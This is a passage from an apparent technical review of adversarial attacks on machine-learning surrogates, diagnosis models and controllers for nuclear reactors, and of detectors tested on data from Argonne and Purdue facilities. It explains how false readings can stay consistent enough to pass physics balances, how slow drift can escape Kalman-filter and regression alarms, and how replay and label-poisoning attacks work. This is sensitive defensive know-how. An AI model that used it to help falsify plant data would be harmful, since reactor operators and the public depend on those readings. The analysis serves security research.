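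Accuracy in ordinary tests predicted vulnerability to attack poorly. POD-DeepONet was the least accurate surrogate without an attack but had the smallest worst-case error under attack. With one altered input, the four models' ranking under attack matched their ranking by ordinary accuracy exactly, but such a match would occur by chance one time in 24, and the differences in accuracy were about as small as the variation between training runs. The surrogates predicted pressure best in ordinary tests, with errors below 1%, but successful attacks distorted it more than any other field.

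### Why the surrogates differed

Roy and colleagues explain the differences by how each surrogate spreads its sensitivity over its inputs. Let s_i be how strongly the whole predicted field responds to a small change in input i. They define an effective number of sensitive inputs:

d = (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i²

d ranges from 1, when only one input matters, to 102, when all 102 matter equally. In the two-sensor example, the largest possible effects are 1 and 1.5, so d = 6.25 / 3.25, or about 1.9.

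MIMONet and NOMAD have a d of about 32, so an attack on one or a few inputs exploits only a small part of their sensitivity. S-DeepONet has a d of 4.35. It reads the heat values in sequence and updates a running summary as it goes. The final summary affects the prediction at every point, so a few false values can distort the entire field.

POD-DeepONet has a d of 1.02, which means that it ignores nearly all its inputs. An attack's success rate therefore barely rises when the attacker alters ten inputs instead of one. The model also builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns for each field, which according to Roy and colleagues limits how badly an attack can distort the result.

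They also point to POD-DeepONet's low average sensitivity per input, but this argument is weaker. The average is low mainly because so many inputs have no effect. The overall sensitivity, √(Σ s_i²), equals the average times 102 divided by √d, which makes POD-DeepONet's overall sensitivity only about a quarter lower than the others'.

### How much of the error is the surrogate's fault

Roy and colleagues measure error against the surrogate's own prediction for the unaltered inputs, not against a fluid simulation of the altered inputs. Their figures therefore combine correct responses to false readings with mistakes by the model, the two effects in the water-level example.

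The correct responses to the altered inputs could be large, because the limit applies to the new value and not to the size of the change. An attack can therefore replace an unusually high reading with one well below average. If the altered inputs describe another ordinary operating condition, the surrogate is probably about as accurate there as it was in testing, and almost all of the measured error would be the correct physical response to those inputs. Roy and colleagues prove something similar. They show that a surrogate that closely matches both the true outputs and their rates of change must be sensitive wherever the real system is. They present this as a reason why accurate surrogates are inherently vulnerable, but it also supports spending money on trustworthy sensors before more robust models.

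S-DeepONet's failures with three altered inputs are harder to explain this way. POD-DeepONet was nearly as accurate while using almost none of its inputs, which suggests that the true pressure and flow in these simulations hardly depend on the rest. S-DeepONet's strong response to some of those inputs is therefore probably a flaw in the model.

### How well the attacks would hide

Only attacks that altered one input fit the description in the paper's abstract, "completely undetectable by standard validation metrics". The researchers' check flagged any prediction more than three standard deviations from normal. Every successful one-input attack passed this check, but none changed a prediction by more than 40%. When three or more inputs were altered, at most 28% of successful attacks passed against any surrogate, and none passed against S-DeepONet. The 62.8% error therefore did not come from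 an undetectable attack.

Checks on the inputs might catch more. In the training data, the 100 heat values always form the same smooth curve, and only its height varies. Replacing one value usually leaves a spike that a comparison with its neighbours would reveal. Roy and colleagues argue that altered inputs would pass standard statistical checks, but their calculation treats the inputs as independent.

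The surrogates predict pressure and velocity but not temperature, so the paper's statements about displaced hot spots and thermal safety margins are speculation about a different model. A surrogate that predicted temperature might well have similar weaknesses, though.

Keeping a model's parameters secret may offer less protection than expected. Against S-DeepONet with three altered inputs, the search that used only outputs succeeded in 94% of cases, while a standard method that used the parameters succeeded in 6%. Against NOMAD with ten altered inputs, the method that used the parameters did better, succeeding in 82% of cases compared with 66% for the output-only search. An attacker without the parameters still needs a copy of the surrogate, or enough access to query it thousands of times without anyone noticing.

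Roy and colleagues suggest combining different surrogates, because an attack on one often failed on another. The evidence for this is strong only for S-DeepONet. Attacks developed on it worked on other surrogates in 2% to 6% of cases. One-input attacks developed on MIMONet and NOMAD succeeded more often against S-DeepONet than against the surrogate used to find them. The success rates of these one-input attacks are also consistent with samples of only eight and eleven attacks.

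### Changing a diagnosis

A diagnosis model outputs a label, so an attacker has to alter its input enough to change that label. Idaho National Laboratory's 2022 prototypes include an attack of this kind on a neural network that identifies a reactor's condition from 27 measurements. The data came from a full-scale simulator of a pressurised water reactor.

The researchers first tested their attack on images. It moves every input a small step in whichever direction makes a chosen wrong label more likely. The attack worked very well on colour images with 15,123 values each and less well on the reactor data, which has 27 inputs. The researchers attribute the difference to the number of inputs. In a linear model where every input has the same weight w and changes by e, the output changes by 27we for the reactor data and by 15,123we for an image, which is 560 times as much.

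Even so, changes of 1%, which could pass for ordinary instrument error, were enough to make the network label some abnormal conditions as normal operation. However, the attack did not work between every pair of conditions. The method also generally alters all the measurements at once, so an attacker would need control of many channels, whereas some of the attacks on the heat-exchanger surrogates needed only one.

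The researchers then tried altered samples on models other than those used to create them. One sample also fooled a decision tree. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training records, mislabelled 7 of 12 samples, but only 2 of those 7 received the label the attacker wanted. An attacker who wants a fault to look normal gains little if the model reports a different fault and the alarm still sounds.

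With 12 samples, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 81%. The researchers compared the classifier's answers with the original labels, not with its answers on the unaltered samples, so some of the seven mistakes may have been unrelated to the attack. The researchers acknowledge that they need many more samples.

Another prototype attacked the training labels. An algorithm could reverse a limited number of labels and chose those that would increase a classifier's errors most. On a small trial data set, the classifier's accuracy stayed constant on the training data but fell steeply on the test data.

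The results on the project's own data were less clear. A linear classifier started with an accuracy of only 72% and reacted erratically, which the researcher thought might be due to a programming error, an unsuitable model or an ineffective attack. A nearest-neighbour classifier started with a higher accuracy, which fell as more labels were reversed. The prototypes therefore show that such attacks are possible, but give little idea of how often the attacks would succeed.

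### A Korean study that is mostly a plan

*Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System* (Chae, Kim and Koo, 2024) concerns a more complete system, which the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has been developing since 2022 to help operators recognise abnormal conditions early. One module checks incoming signals and reconstructs any that look faulty, and another diagnoses the plant's condition. Others predict how the plant will behave, including the time left before a reactor trip, and suggest what operators should do.

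The system only advises operators, so an attack would have to influence what they do. Chae and colleagues worry that it could present a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. They expect operators to become suspicious if the data look too strange, so they want to find the smallest changes to the data that would cause a misdiagnosis. They also plan to plant backdoors that pre-installation checks could miss.

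Chae and colleagues report no attack on the diagnosis model and no test of the defences they list, although they conclude that their study "has highlighted the feasibility of inducing misdiagnosis". Their only result is a pilot analysis of how much each measurement contributed to the model's diagnosis in three simulated accidents. In one of them, a steam-demand accident, a single peak stood out, and they suggest that interfering with the data there could have a large effect.

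This may be true, but a measurement that contributes little to a model's output can still be more vulnerable than one that contributes a lot. In the two-sensor example, the level reading contributes all 44 points of the forecast and the flow reading contributes nothing, because F − 500 is zero. Yet an attacker can do more damage by altering the flow reading. To find the diagnosis model's weak points, the researchers will have to alter its inputs and see how its diagnoses change.

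The modules will also have to be tested together. The signal checker might repair a false reading before it reaches the diagnosis module, so an attack that works on the diagnosis module alone could fail against the whole system. An attacker who knows about the checker might look for false readings that it accepts.

Chae and colleagues leave out attacks that require full knowledge of the model, because they consider them highly unlikely for nuclear plant software. That excludes a supplier's employee or an intruder in the development system, both of whom appear in Idaho National Laboratory's threat assessments. It would be better to include these attackers as a worst case, even if few people could have that knowledge.

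### Attacks on training settings

An attacker can also change how a model learns without altering any data. In *Protecting and Defending against Autonomous Control Systems and Digital Twin Cyber Attacks*, Spirito, Zhang and Hossain (2023) study changes to *hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose before training. This is a form of model tampering. The target is a neural network that forecasts temperature in a simulated pressurised water reactor, and the attacker can change five settings:

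- The learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the parameters.
- The number of passes through the training data.
- The dropout rate, which is the share of neurons that training switches off at random to stop the network from memorising its data.
- The size of the network's layers.
- The activation function, which determines how a neuron responds to its input.

A crude attacker changes these settings at random, and staff would probably notice the effect quickly. A careful attacker chooses values that make the model only slightly worse and varies them over time. In this scenario, both need access to the training data, so they could probably poison it as well.

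The learning rate, the number of passes and the dropout rate normally have no effect once training ends. The attack therefore mainly threatens plants whose models keep learning during operation. If a plant installs a finished model and retrains it only in a protected development system, an intruder in the plant can change much less. Changing the activation function could still distort a finished model immediately.

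The proposed response uses linear regression on a window of recent data to predict the next value. It activates when the observed value differs too much from the prediction or when the model's error on validation data exceeds a limit. The software then corrects the settings. It can also restore the last trusted values, alert the administrators and pause training so that the model doesn't learn anything harmful.

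A slow attack shows why both triggers are necessary. In an invented example, tampering adds 1 percentage point to the model's error each week, and each trigger allows 5 points. The regression soon learns the upward trend and predicts the next week's error almost perfectly, so its trigger never fires, even after the error has grown by 20 points in 20 weeks. The fixed-limit trigger fires in the sixth week.

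Spirito and colleagues simulated attacks over 200 passes through the training data. With the response switched on, the learning rate and dropout rate stayed steadier, the training error was lower and the validation accuracy was higher. The response exists to correct those two settings, so their steadiness is unsurprising. The results are presented as graphs without summary statistics, and the paper does not report how often the response reacted to harmless changes. A matrix showing attacks of different sophistication contains random numbers and is only an illustration.

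A much simpler defence could probably provide most of the same protection. To restore trusted settings, the plant must already have a protected record of them. Software could compare the current settings with that record before each training run and block the run if they differ. The more elaborate method is useful mainly when a model legitimately changes its own settings, because a fixed record would then go out of date.

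The report ends with two fictional cases, neither set at a nuclear plant. In the first, an attacker gradually trains a research facility's security model to accept higher temperatures, and an intruder then enters the facility. In the second, a bank stops a similar attack by comparing its live model with a digital twin. Both attacks rely mainly on false temperature readings, so they are closer to false data injection and data poisoning than to an attack on training settings.

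The bank's defence resets the model to an earlier version and retrains it on verified data, which is sensible after either kind of attack. The accompanying simulation also smooths the false sensor readings with a moving average, which would be risky in a reactor. If the software averages ten readings, the first average after a sudden real change shows only a tenth of that change, so the model would detect a real fault late.

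### Learned controllers and feedback

The attacks described so far target models that predict or diagnose. A reinforcement-learning controller is harder to assess because its actions change the plant and therefore its next input. Attacks on learning agents that operate simulated power grids give some reason to expect that a controller that scores well under ordinary conditions can still be easy to mislead. The success rates of these attacks do not carry over to reactors. A grid agent typically chooses among ways to reconnect lines and fails when the grid blacks out, whereas a reactor controller might move a valve or a control drum by small amounts, with a separate protection system that can shut the reactor down.

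Feedback can make two controllers that look equally safe behave very differently. Let e be the gap between the true water level and its target, and let δ be the false amount that an attacker adds to the reading. At each step, an invented controller corrects the gap it sees, multiplied by a gain g:

e_(t+1) = e_t − g × (e_t + δ_t)

Suppose the level starts on target and the false amount δ can be at most 1 point in either direction. With g = 0.5, the level never moves more than 1 point from its target under any such attack. With g = 1.8, the controller still settles on the target when its readings are true, and a constant false reading still produces a lasting gap of only 1 point. But if δ changes direction in step with the plant, the gap can approach 1.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 9 points. Testing one reading at a time, or only constant errors, would miss this, so engineers have to run the controller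 together with a simulation of the plant and vary the attack over time.

The microreactor controllers described earlier were trained on a surrogate model to position their control drums. Training rewards whatever works on the surrogate, so a controller may come to rely on the surrogate's errors, even without an attack. A test on the same surrogate would miss this problem. Running the trained controller on the slower physics simulation would be a much better check.

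A simulation of the plant does not show whether anyone could carry out the attack. Roy and colleagues assume that the attacker can already alter readings on their way to the surrogate, and state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Their search also took about two minutes per case. Conditions in a running plant might change before it finished, so an attacker would need to prepare the false readings in advance or find an alteration that works across many conditions. The researchers did not test either approach on a live system.

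## Tests of attack detection on data from real facilities

Plants can try to detect false measurements with software that compares live readings with those expected in normal operation. The software has to distinguish an attack from an equipment fault, and both from a normal change such as a planned power reduction.

Suppose the reading of feedwater flow into a steam generator drops by 20%. Other readings help to explain why:

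| Cause | Steam flow | Water level | Network records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned power reduction | Falls too | Stays near its programmed value | Normal |
| Valve sticks partly closed | Little change at first | Falls | Normal |
| Flow meter fails | Little change at first | Rises, because the controller adds water | Normal |
| Attacker falsifies the flow reading | Little change at first | Rises, because the controller adds water | May show an intrusion |

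A failed meter and a falsified reading can look identical in the plant's measurements. Most tests on data from real facilities therefore measure how well a detector separates attacked data from normal data, which is easier than telling attacks from equipment failures.

### Argonne's sodium loop

*A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four detection methods using records from a test loop at the US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory. The loop circulates molten sodium, the coolant planned for some advanced reactors, but contains no nuclear fuel. The attacks involved the loop's cold trap, which cleans the sodium by cooling it until impurities crystallise. Too little cooling leaves the impurities in the sodium, and too much can freeze the sodium.

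The loop produces nearly 12,000 sensor readings and control settings. The researchers kept 214 that were attack targets or related to them, and reduced these to one value each every 30 seconds. The detectors learned from 30 days of normal operation and scored several hours of attacked data. Because the attacked data were edited copies of a real record, the researchers could compare them with the unaltered values for the same hours.

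Choosing the 214 values this way made the task easier. Plant staff would not know in advance which readings an attacker would alter, and monitoring all 12,000 would create more opportunities for false alarms.

The 12 attack scenarios included slow sensor drift, oscillating flow readings, false valve positions, delayed signals and data copied from one simulated site to another. Each ran at 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100% of its maximum strength. Attacks that multiplied a reading changed it by about 1% at the weakest setting and halved or doubled it at the strongest. Four methods, 12 scenarios and five strengths make 240 experiments, so the published total of 243 apparently includes a few baseline runs.

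### Four ways to score a reading

*Change-point detection* learns each sensor's usual average and spread, then looks for sudden shifts in either. It uses the highest score from any sensor at each moment, so hundreds of normal readings cannot mask a single abnormal one.

The second method uses *long short-term memory* (LSTM) networks, a type of recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. Each sensor has its own network, which predicts that sensor's next value from the last 25 minutes of readings from all the sensors. A large prediction error suggests an attack.

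*Dependency violation* detection learns which readings normally move together, such as a flow and a downstream temperature. It then measures how much these relationships have changed in a 5- to 15-minute window centred on each moment. An attacker who keeps every reading within its normal range can still break these relationships.

The autoencoder compresses the readings into four numbers and takes its score from the sensor it reconstructs least accurately. Scoring by the worst sensor avoids a weakness of the Georgia Tech and Idaho test bed's fault detector, which averaged its error over 70 variables.

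Blakely and colleagues compared the methods by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random attacked sample scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | Mean AUC | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 0.785 | 0.219 | 1.000 |
| LSTM | 0.636 | 0.568 | 0.823 |
| Dependency violation | 0.621 | 0.000 | 0.823 |
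| Autoencoder | 0.580 | 0.091 | 0.920 |

Change-point detection did best in 10 of the 12 scenarios. The dependency-violation method did best against coordinated attacks on several simulated sites, with an AUC of 0.810. These attacks were also the easiest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.739 across the four methods.

The ranking could change with more work. The researchers barely tuned the models and describe the results as a lower bound on what each method could achieve. The training data also differed. Change-point detection used the whole normal record, while the other three methods used only periods when many readings were changing, which excluded about 80% to 90% of steady operation. The researchers excluded it because networks trained on steady data had been poor at telling attacks from noise. But a network trained on little steady data may also give high scores to normal steady operation,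 which would lower the AUC.

The hardest attack to detect, with an average AUC of 0.592, rounded the sensor readings and added a little random noise. For example, a temperature that normally varies between 23.47°C and 23.52°C becomes a steady 23.5°C. Change-point detection is designed to find unusual changes, so it sometimes gave the attacked data lower scores than the normal data, and its AUC fell below 0.5. The LSTM networks did best on this attack, with an AUC of 0.689. A detector could also raise an alarm when a reading varies too little, but replacing a sensor with a less precise one would trigger it too.

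### What an AUC of 0.785 means in daily use

An AUC does not specify how often a detector will raise a false alarm. That depends on the alarm threshold, and also on the shape of the scores. As an illustration, assume that normal and attacked scores both follow bell curves of the same width, with averages d standard deviations apart. Then:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.785 gives d ≈ 1.12, so the two curves overlap heavily. At one score every 30 seconds, the detector produces 2,880 a day.

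| Threshold chosen to | False alarms per day | Attacked samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag 90% of attacked samples | About 1,630 | 90% |
| Flag 5% of normal samples | 144 | 30% |
| Give one false alarm a day | 1 | 1% |

Blakely and colleagues set the default threshold for change-point detection at the 95th percentile, which corresponds to the middle row if the percentile is calculated from data on normal operation. For the LSTM networks and the autoencoder, they used the 85th percentile, which would flag 432 normal samples a day. These settings do not affect the AUC, which covers every possible threshold.

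Real attacks are rare, which makes the alarms even harder to use. If a plant suffered one four-hour attack a year, the middle setting would produce about 143 true alarms and 52,500 false ones. Only about one alarm in 370 would be real, so operators would probably stop investigating alarms long before the attack.

The strictest setting's 1% detection rate per sample understates its chance of detecting a long attack, because the detector scores many samples. A four-hour attack produces 480. If their scores were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be over 99%. But successive readings of a slowly changing temperature are nearly the same, so their scores are too. If the attack offered only eight independent chances, one every half hour, the probability of an alarm would be about 9%.

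Requiring several high scores in a row would remove many brief false alarms but would also delay the warning. The number of false alarms per day and the time to detect an attack would be more useful to a plant operator than the AUC.

### Why stronger attacks were mostly no easier to detect

Attack strength made little difference to detection in the Argonne tests, although one would expect doubling a reading to be easier to detect than changing it by 1%. The clearest positive correlation between strength and AUC was only 0.249, for data copied between sites. In two scenarios, stronger attacks appeared harder to detect, with correlations of −0.280 and −0.245.

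Blakely and colleagues suggest that these two attacks may camouflage themselves as they grow stronger, but chance is a simpler explanation. Each scenario has 20 results, from four methods at five strengths. Even if strength had no effect, nearly a quarter of scenarios would show a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.280. Mixing four methods with very different average scores also makes it harder to find any real effect of strength within one method.

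The researchers offer two better explanations for the general pattern. A detector may have a fairly sharp boundary, so that strengthening an attack makes no difference unless the attack crosses it. The researchers may also have varied the wrong properties. For example, a score based on jumps between readings responds when a false offset begins but not while it continues. Making the offset ten times larger makes the jump more obvious, but the jump doesn't last any longer.

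The labelling may also matter. The researchers labelled every moment in an attacked record as an attack. Some attacks, such as brief temperature spikes, would leave many moments unchanged. If only a share a of the record contains altered readings, a detector that recognises all of them still has to guess on the rest, and its best possible AUC is:

a × 1 + (1 − a) × 0.5 = 0.5 + a/2

With a = 0.4, the AUC cannot exceed 0.70, however strong the attack is.

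The detectors may have responded partly to a side effect of preparing the attacked files. Running the whole procedure with a zero-strength attack would test this, because the AUC should be 0.5 if there is no such effect.

### Checking readings against physics

The four methods learn what is normal from past data. Argonne's team also tried an existing diagnostic program, PRO-AID (Parameter-Free Reasoning Operator for Automated Identification and Diagnosis), which checks whether readings satisfy equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. The amount by which readings miss an equation is called the residual. If the residual stays larger than measurement error can explain, there may be a fault or an attack.

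Take an invented pipe carrying 10 kilograms of sodium per second, which splits into branch A with 6 and branch B with 4. Nothing accumulates at the junction, so the residual should be zero:

r = m_main − m_A − m_B

If each flow meter is typically off by 0.1 kilograms per second, independently of the others, the residual is typically off by √3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17 kilograms per second. An alarm set at three times this value, 0.52 kilograms per second, will rarely sound by chance.

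| Readings | Main pipe | Branch A | Branch B | Residual | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | No |
| One false reading | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Two consistent false readings | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |

The balance detects the single false reading, even though 5 kilograms per second may be normal for branch A. It does not detect the pair of false readings because their errors cancel.

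A second equation can catch the pair. Suppose a cooler on branch A lowers the sodium's temperature by 10°C. Each kilogram of sodium gives up about 1.3 kilojoules per degree, so the true flow of 6 kilograms per second releases 6 × 1.3 × 10 = 78 kilowatts. The false flow of 5 kilograms per second implies only 65 kilowatts, which is inconsistent with measurements showing that the cooling air absorbs 78. An attacker can avoid this inconsistency by also reporting a temperature drop of 12°C, since 5 × 1.3 × 12 = 78. Each new equation forces the attacker to control more readings, but a complete and consistent set of false readings still passes.

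Engineers can write a set of linear balances as r = Bx, where x contains the readings, B the coefficients and r the residuals. Adding false amounts δ to the readings changes the residuals by Bδ, so the balances cannot detect them when Bδ = 0. For the three flows and one balance, two independent choices of δ meet this condition. Each further independent balance on the same readings removes one.

PRO-AID also fills gaps between instruments with *virtual sensors*, which are values calculated from other measurements. If branch B had no meter, the program could calculate its flow as the main flow minus the flow in branch A. A false reading of 5 in branch A would then give a false 5 in branch B, and the residual would be zero. A virtual sensor therefore helps detection only if its value can be checked against another equation.

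Finally, the program estimates how likely different explanations are, such as a biased sensor, a sticking valve or false data. An operator can trace each conclusion back to the equations behind it, which is much harder with an autoencoder's score.

Blakely and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a heat exchanger in the sodium loop. They added 5°C and noise to one temperature reading, which pushed it above the level at which a nearby heater should switch off. The heater stayed on, and the calculated heat transfer also departed from its expected value.

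The heat-transfer check uses the log mean temperature difference, an average of the temperature gaps at the two ends of the exchanger:

ΔT_LM = (ΔT₁ − ΔT₂) / ln(ΔT₁ / ΔT₂)

With illustrative temperature gaps of 40°C and 50°C, the result is 44.8°C. If a false reading widens the second gap to 55°C, the result rises to 47.1°C. If the attacker instead raises both readings at that end by 5°C, the gap stays at 50°C and the result does not change. In the second demonstration, the researchers altered two temperature readings together, and the heat-transfer check hardly reacted. They expected other equations to reveal the attack, and the heater was again on when the reported temperature meant it should be off.

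The heater evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers edited recorded data, in which the real heater had responded to the true temperature. If an attacker altered the reading before it reached the heater's controller, the heater would switch off, matching the altered reading. The mismatch would appear only if the attacker altered a copy of the reading on its way to the monitoring system, or if the controller was compromised.

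The same problem affects the proposed way of telling attacks from faults. In the demonstration, the researchers treat a wrong sensor reading as a fault if the controller responds to it, and as an attack if the controller's behavior doesn't match it. But their classification scheme also includes sensor attacks in which the controller responds consistently to the false reading, and such an attack could look just like a biased sensor.

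PRO-AID has no published detection or false-alarm rates from these tests. In the proposed workflow, an ordinary data-driven detector first picks out unusual readings, and PRO-AID then analyses those related to critical functions. An attack that the first detector misses may therefore never reach PRO-AID's physical checks.

### Locating replayed signals at Purdue's reactor

Old measurements that were recorded together generally satisfy the physical balances, because they were accurate when recorded. If an attack replays data for only part of the plant, the replayed values can still contradict the live readings from the rest.

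*An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis, 2025) used such contradictions to find replayed signals in data from PUR-1, Purdue's small research reactor. In its scenario, an operator trips the reactor but the displays continue to show steady high power. The researchers repeated 20 seconds of earlier steady readings five times over the record of the trip. They prepared six versions, with one to six false signals.

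The detector is an autoencoder with LSTM layers that processes ten seconds of readings at a time. It is unsupervised, meaning it needs no labelled examples of attacks. The researchers used nine of the reactor's more than 2,000 signals. They trained the model on full operating cycles of about an hour and a half each, then on records of trips, because the full cycles had not prepared it for such sudden changes.

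With an alarm threshold of 0.15, the detector classified 97% of moments correctly in normal data and 96% to 98% in the attacked records. But the attacked records contain 100 seconds of attack in about 800 seconds of data, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 87.5% of the time. At a threshold of 0.20, accuracy on the attack with one false signal was 88%, about what it would be if the detector had missed almost the entire attack. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 barely affected accuracy on the other five attacks.

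Even the better threshold flags 3% of normal moments. If that rate held throughout, it would flag 108 seconds in every hour of normal operation, although many of these would probably cluster during start-up and shutdown, when the model's errors are largest.

After an alarm, the software has to work out which signals are false. It uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among those who contributed to it. Here the result is the autoencoder's error, and the contributors are the signals. The software replaces different combinations of signals with their expected behaviour after a trip and records how the error changes. If f(S) is the error when only the signals in set S keep their reported values, the share of signal i among p signals is:

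φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

An invented example has two signals, A and B. The error is 0.05 when both take their expected values, 0.15 when only A keeps its reported value, 0.25 when only B does, and 0.45 when both do. Changing A from its expected to its reported value raises the error by 0.10 if B has its expected value and by 0.20 if B has its reported value, so A's share is the average, 0.15. B's share, calculated the same way, is 0.25. The two shares add up to the whole increase of 0.40.

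The method correctly identified which signals were false in all six attacks, with 95% to 99% accuracy for individual signals. It generally took about ten seconds to show a clear pattern, and it kept flagging signals for about ten seconds after the attack ended. A list of suspect signals is far more useful to an operator than a general alarm like the one at the Georgia Tech and Idaho test bed, where one false reading made most variables look wrong.

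The result depends on three signals that the researchers deliberately did not falsify. These signals showed whether each control rod was moving in, moving out or staying still, so they contradicted the false readings of steady operation. If an attacker replayed all nine signals, the autoencoder would receive a complete set of genuine readings from normal operation and would probably raise no alarm. Many other reactor signals could expose the deception, but only if the detector uses them.

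The explanation also requires a known baseline of expected behaviour. The researchers used typical behaviour during a trip, since a long-term average would have been misleading. This works well for an event that unfolds in much the same way each time, but an unplanned transient that could take many different courses may have no reliable baseline.

Vasili and colleagues think repeating patterns in the Shapley values can distinguish a replay from other false data. In this test, the patterns repeated because the replay looped the same 20 seconds of data. An attacker with a longer recording would not need to loop it. A broken sensor stuck on one value might also produce a steady disagreement like a replay's.

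Dahm and colleagues earlier tried a related method on PUR-1 data. They trained an LSTM network to predict one important signal from the others and used Shapley values to explain any large error. According to Vasili and colleagues, that method is less suitable when the attacker falsifies the predicted signal, which is one reason they reconstructed all nine signals.

### Information in the noise

Real signals contain noise, which is small, irregular variation from the physical process and the electronics. An attacker who invents a plausible average value may fail to reproduce it. In 2024, Gkouliaras and colleagues, also at Purdue, analysed this noise to look for false data injection. Replay attacks are harder to expose this way because the recorded signals contain genuine noise.

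Engineers can make replays easier to detect by adding a *watermark*. The controller makes small random changes to its commands, and the true measurements respond to them. An old recording contains the response to earlier changes, so it does not match the current ones. Mo and Sinopoli proved in 2009 that this can work for a simplified linear system. Zhao and Smidts extended the idea to nuclear plants in 2020 and added a second test to distinguish replays from other anomalies. They used synthetic data. The random changes cause some extra wear and slightly disturb the process, so they must stay small.

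Hany Abdel-Khalik's group at Purdue developed a different method, called *covert cognizance*, which hides information about the system's state in small variations of its signals. Software with the secret code can read this information and check whether the signals are still consistent with one another. Since the hidden information changes with the plant's state, an old recording will contain outdated information.

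In a simple hypothetical version, a flow signal carries one hidden yes-or-no fact each second, such as whether a certain temperature was above its average ten seconds earlier. A false signal would match each fact about half the time by chance, so its probability of matching 20 independent facts would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If the facts are not independent, the attacker's chances are much better. Rounding or averaging the readings would destroy the hidden information, so the 30-second averages in Argonne's study would not be suitable.

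### The 2026 digital twin

*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a digital twin of the reactor. Data flow only from the reactor to the twin. The twin can send commands to separate test equipment in the reactor pool, but not to the reactor's own control system.

One part of the twin uses a *Kalman filter*, which predicts the next measurement from a model of the reactor and then corrects its estimate when the measurement arrives. If ν is the gap between the measurement and the prediction, and S is the usual variance of that gap, the alarm score for a single signal is:

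g = ν² / S

For a 5% false-alarm probability, the limit is 3.84. Suppose the filter predicts 50.0% power, the reading is 50.9%, and the gap usually has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Then g = 0.81 / 0.16 ≈ 5.1, which exceeds the limit, so an alarm sounds.

At one check per second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean 4,320 false alarms a day. The designers therefore allow for an additional safety margin, and can count alarms over time to tell a brief response to a new power setting from a lasting problem. This should remove many of the false alarms.

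Slow drift could still go undetected, because the filter corrects itself towards the false readings. In a simple version, the filter closes a fraction K of the gap between its estimate and the reading at each step, while the attacker raises the reading by b. The gap then settles at b/K. With K = 0.2 and b = 0.05 percentage points per second, it settles at 0.25 points, and g is only about 0.4. After 100 seconds, the reading is 5 points too high and the attack alone has not triggered an alarm. A physical model that limits how far power can change without rod movement would make this attack harder.

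The twin also uses Shapley values to explain anomalies. It includes a *random forest*, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. According to Theos and colleagues, the random forest can distinguish between normal operation, cyber events and other abnormal events by using data from both the reactor and its computer network.

### Combining network, system and process data

Network data can help identify an attack when plant measurements alone cannot. In 2019, Fan Zhang of Georgia Tech, with Kodituwakku and other colleagues, proposed a layered detector that uses three kinds of data: network data on which machines are communicating, system data on what the computers are doing, and process data on what is happening in the plant. If a flow reading changes suddenly and a controller also receives commands from an unfamiliar computer, an attack is much more likely than a failed meter.

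Process data remain necessary because an attacker may leave few traces elsewhere. For example, an authorised engineer who sends a harmful command through the usual computer might not trigger a network alarm. In later slides, *Enhancing Cybersecurity of Nuclear Systems using Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang stresses that only process data can reveal a change in the process itself. In one example, a model that learns normal relationships between plant variables responds soon after malicious code starts to run. Zhang describes the detection as fast and the true-positive rate as high, but gives no error rates.

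Layers reduce missed attacks most when they fail independently. Suppose three layers miss 30%, 20% and 40% of attacks. If any one can raise the alarm, only 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.4% of attacks escape all three. But if each layer also falsely flags 1% of normal samples, together they flag almost 3%. Requiring two layers to agree would greatly reduce false alarms but miss more attacks, especially those that leave evidence in only one layer.

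Georgia Tech's iFAN project connects a full plant simulator to a real industrial controller, a data network and a three-dimensional model of the plant. In *iFAN Ecosystem*, Do, Meece and colleagues (2026) replace the normal cooling-water temperature of about 14.8°C with a false value of 200°C. The false value travels through the network, and the area around the sensor turns red in the three-dimensional model. The demonstration shows that the parts of the system are connected, but the researchers did not measure detection. A simple check on permitted values would have caught such an implausible temperature.

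In earlier work on the same equipment, malicious logic in a controller made the feedwater pumps oscillate rapidly, which could damage them, while reactor power and the steam generator's water level looked almost normal. A detector that monitored only power and water level could miss this attack. A detector that averaged the pump data over 30 seconds could also miss it, because several rapid swings would cancel out within each average. Blakely and colleagues chose 30-second averages for attacks that develop over minutes, and recommend faster sampling for rapid changes.

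### Attacks on recorded data and attackers who adapt

The researchers seldom attacked a running facility. At Argonne, they edited records of the sodium loop. At Purdue, Vasili and colleagues inserted old readings into records of real reactor trips. In the iFAN demonstration, the false temperature came from a simulator. The alarm example for Purdue's digital twin uses normal operation, and the twin's tests of lost network data use a model of the network. Zhang's example seems to be the exception because it runs malicious code, though apparently on a test bed rather than in a working plant.

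When an attack is simulated by editing recorded data, the other readings do not respond to it. In a running plant, a false low reading of the water level would make the controller add water, and other readings would soon change. These changes could make the attack easier to detect, because more sensors would show something unusual. They could also remove useful evidence. If the controller of Argonne's heater had received the false temperature, the heater's operation would have been consistent with it. The published detection rates could therefore be too high or too low for a real plant. Argonne's team plans to have security testers carry out controlled attacks on the loop or a similar facility, which would help to show whether the rates are accurate.

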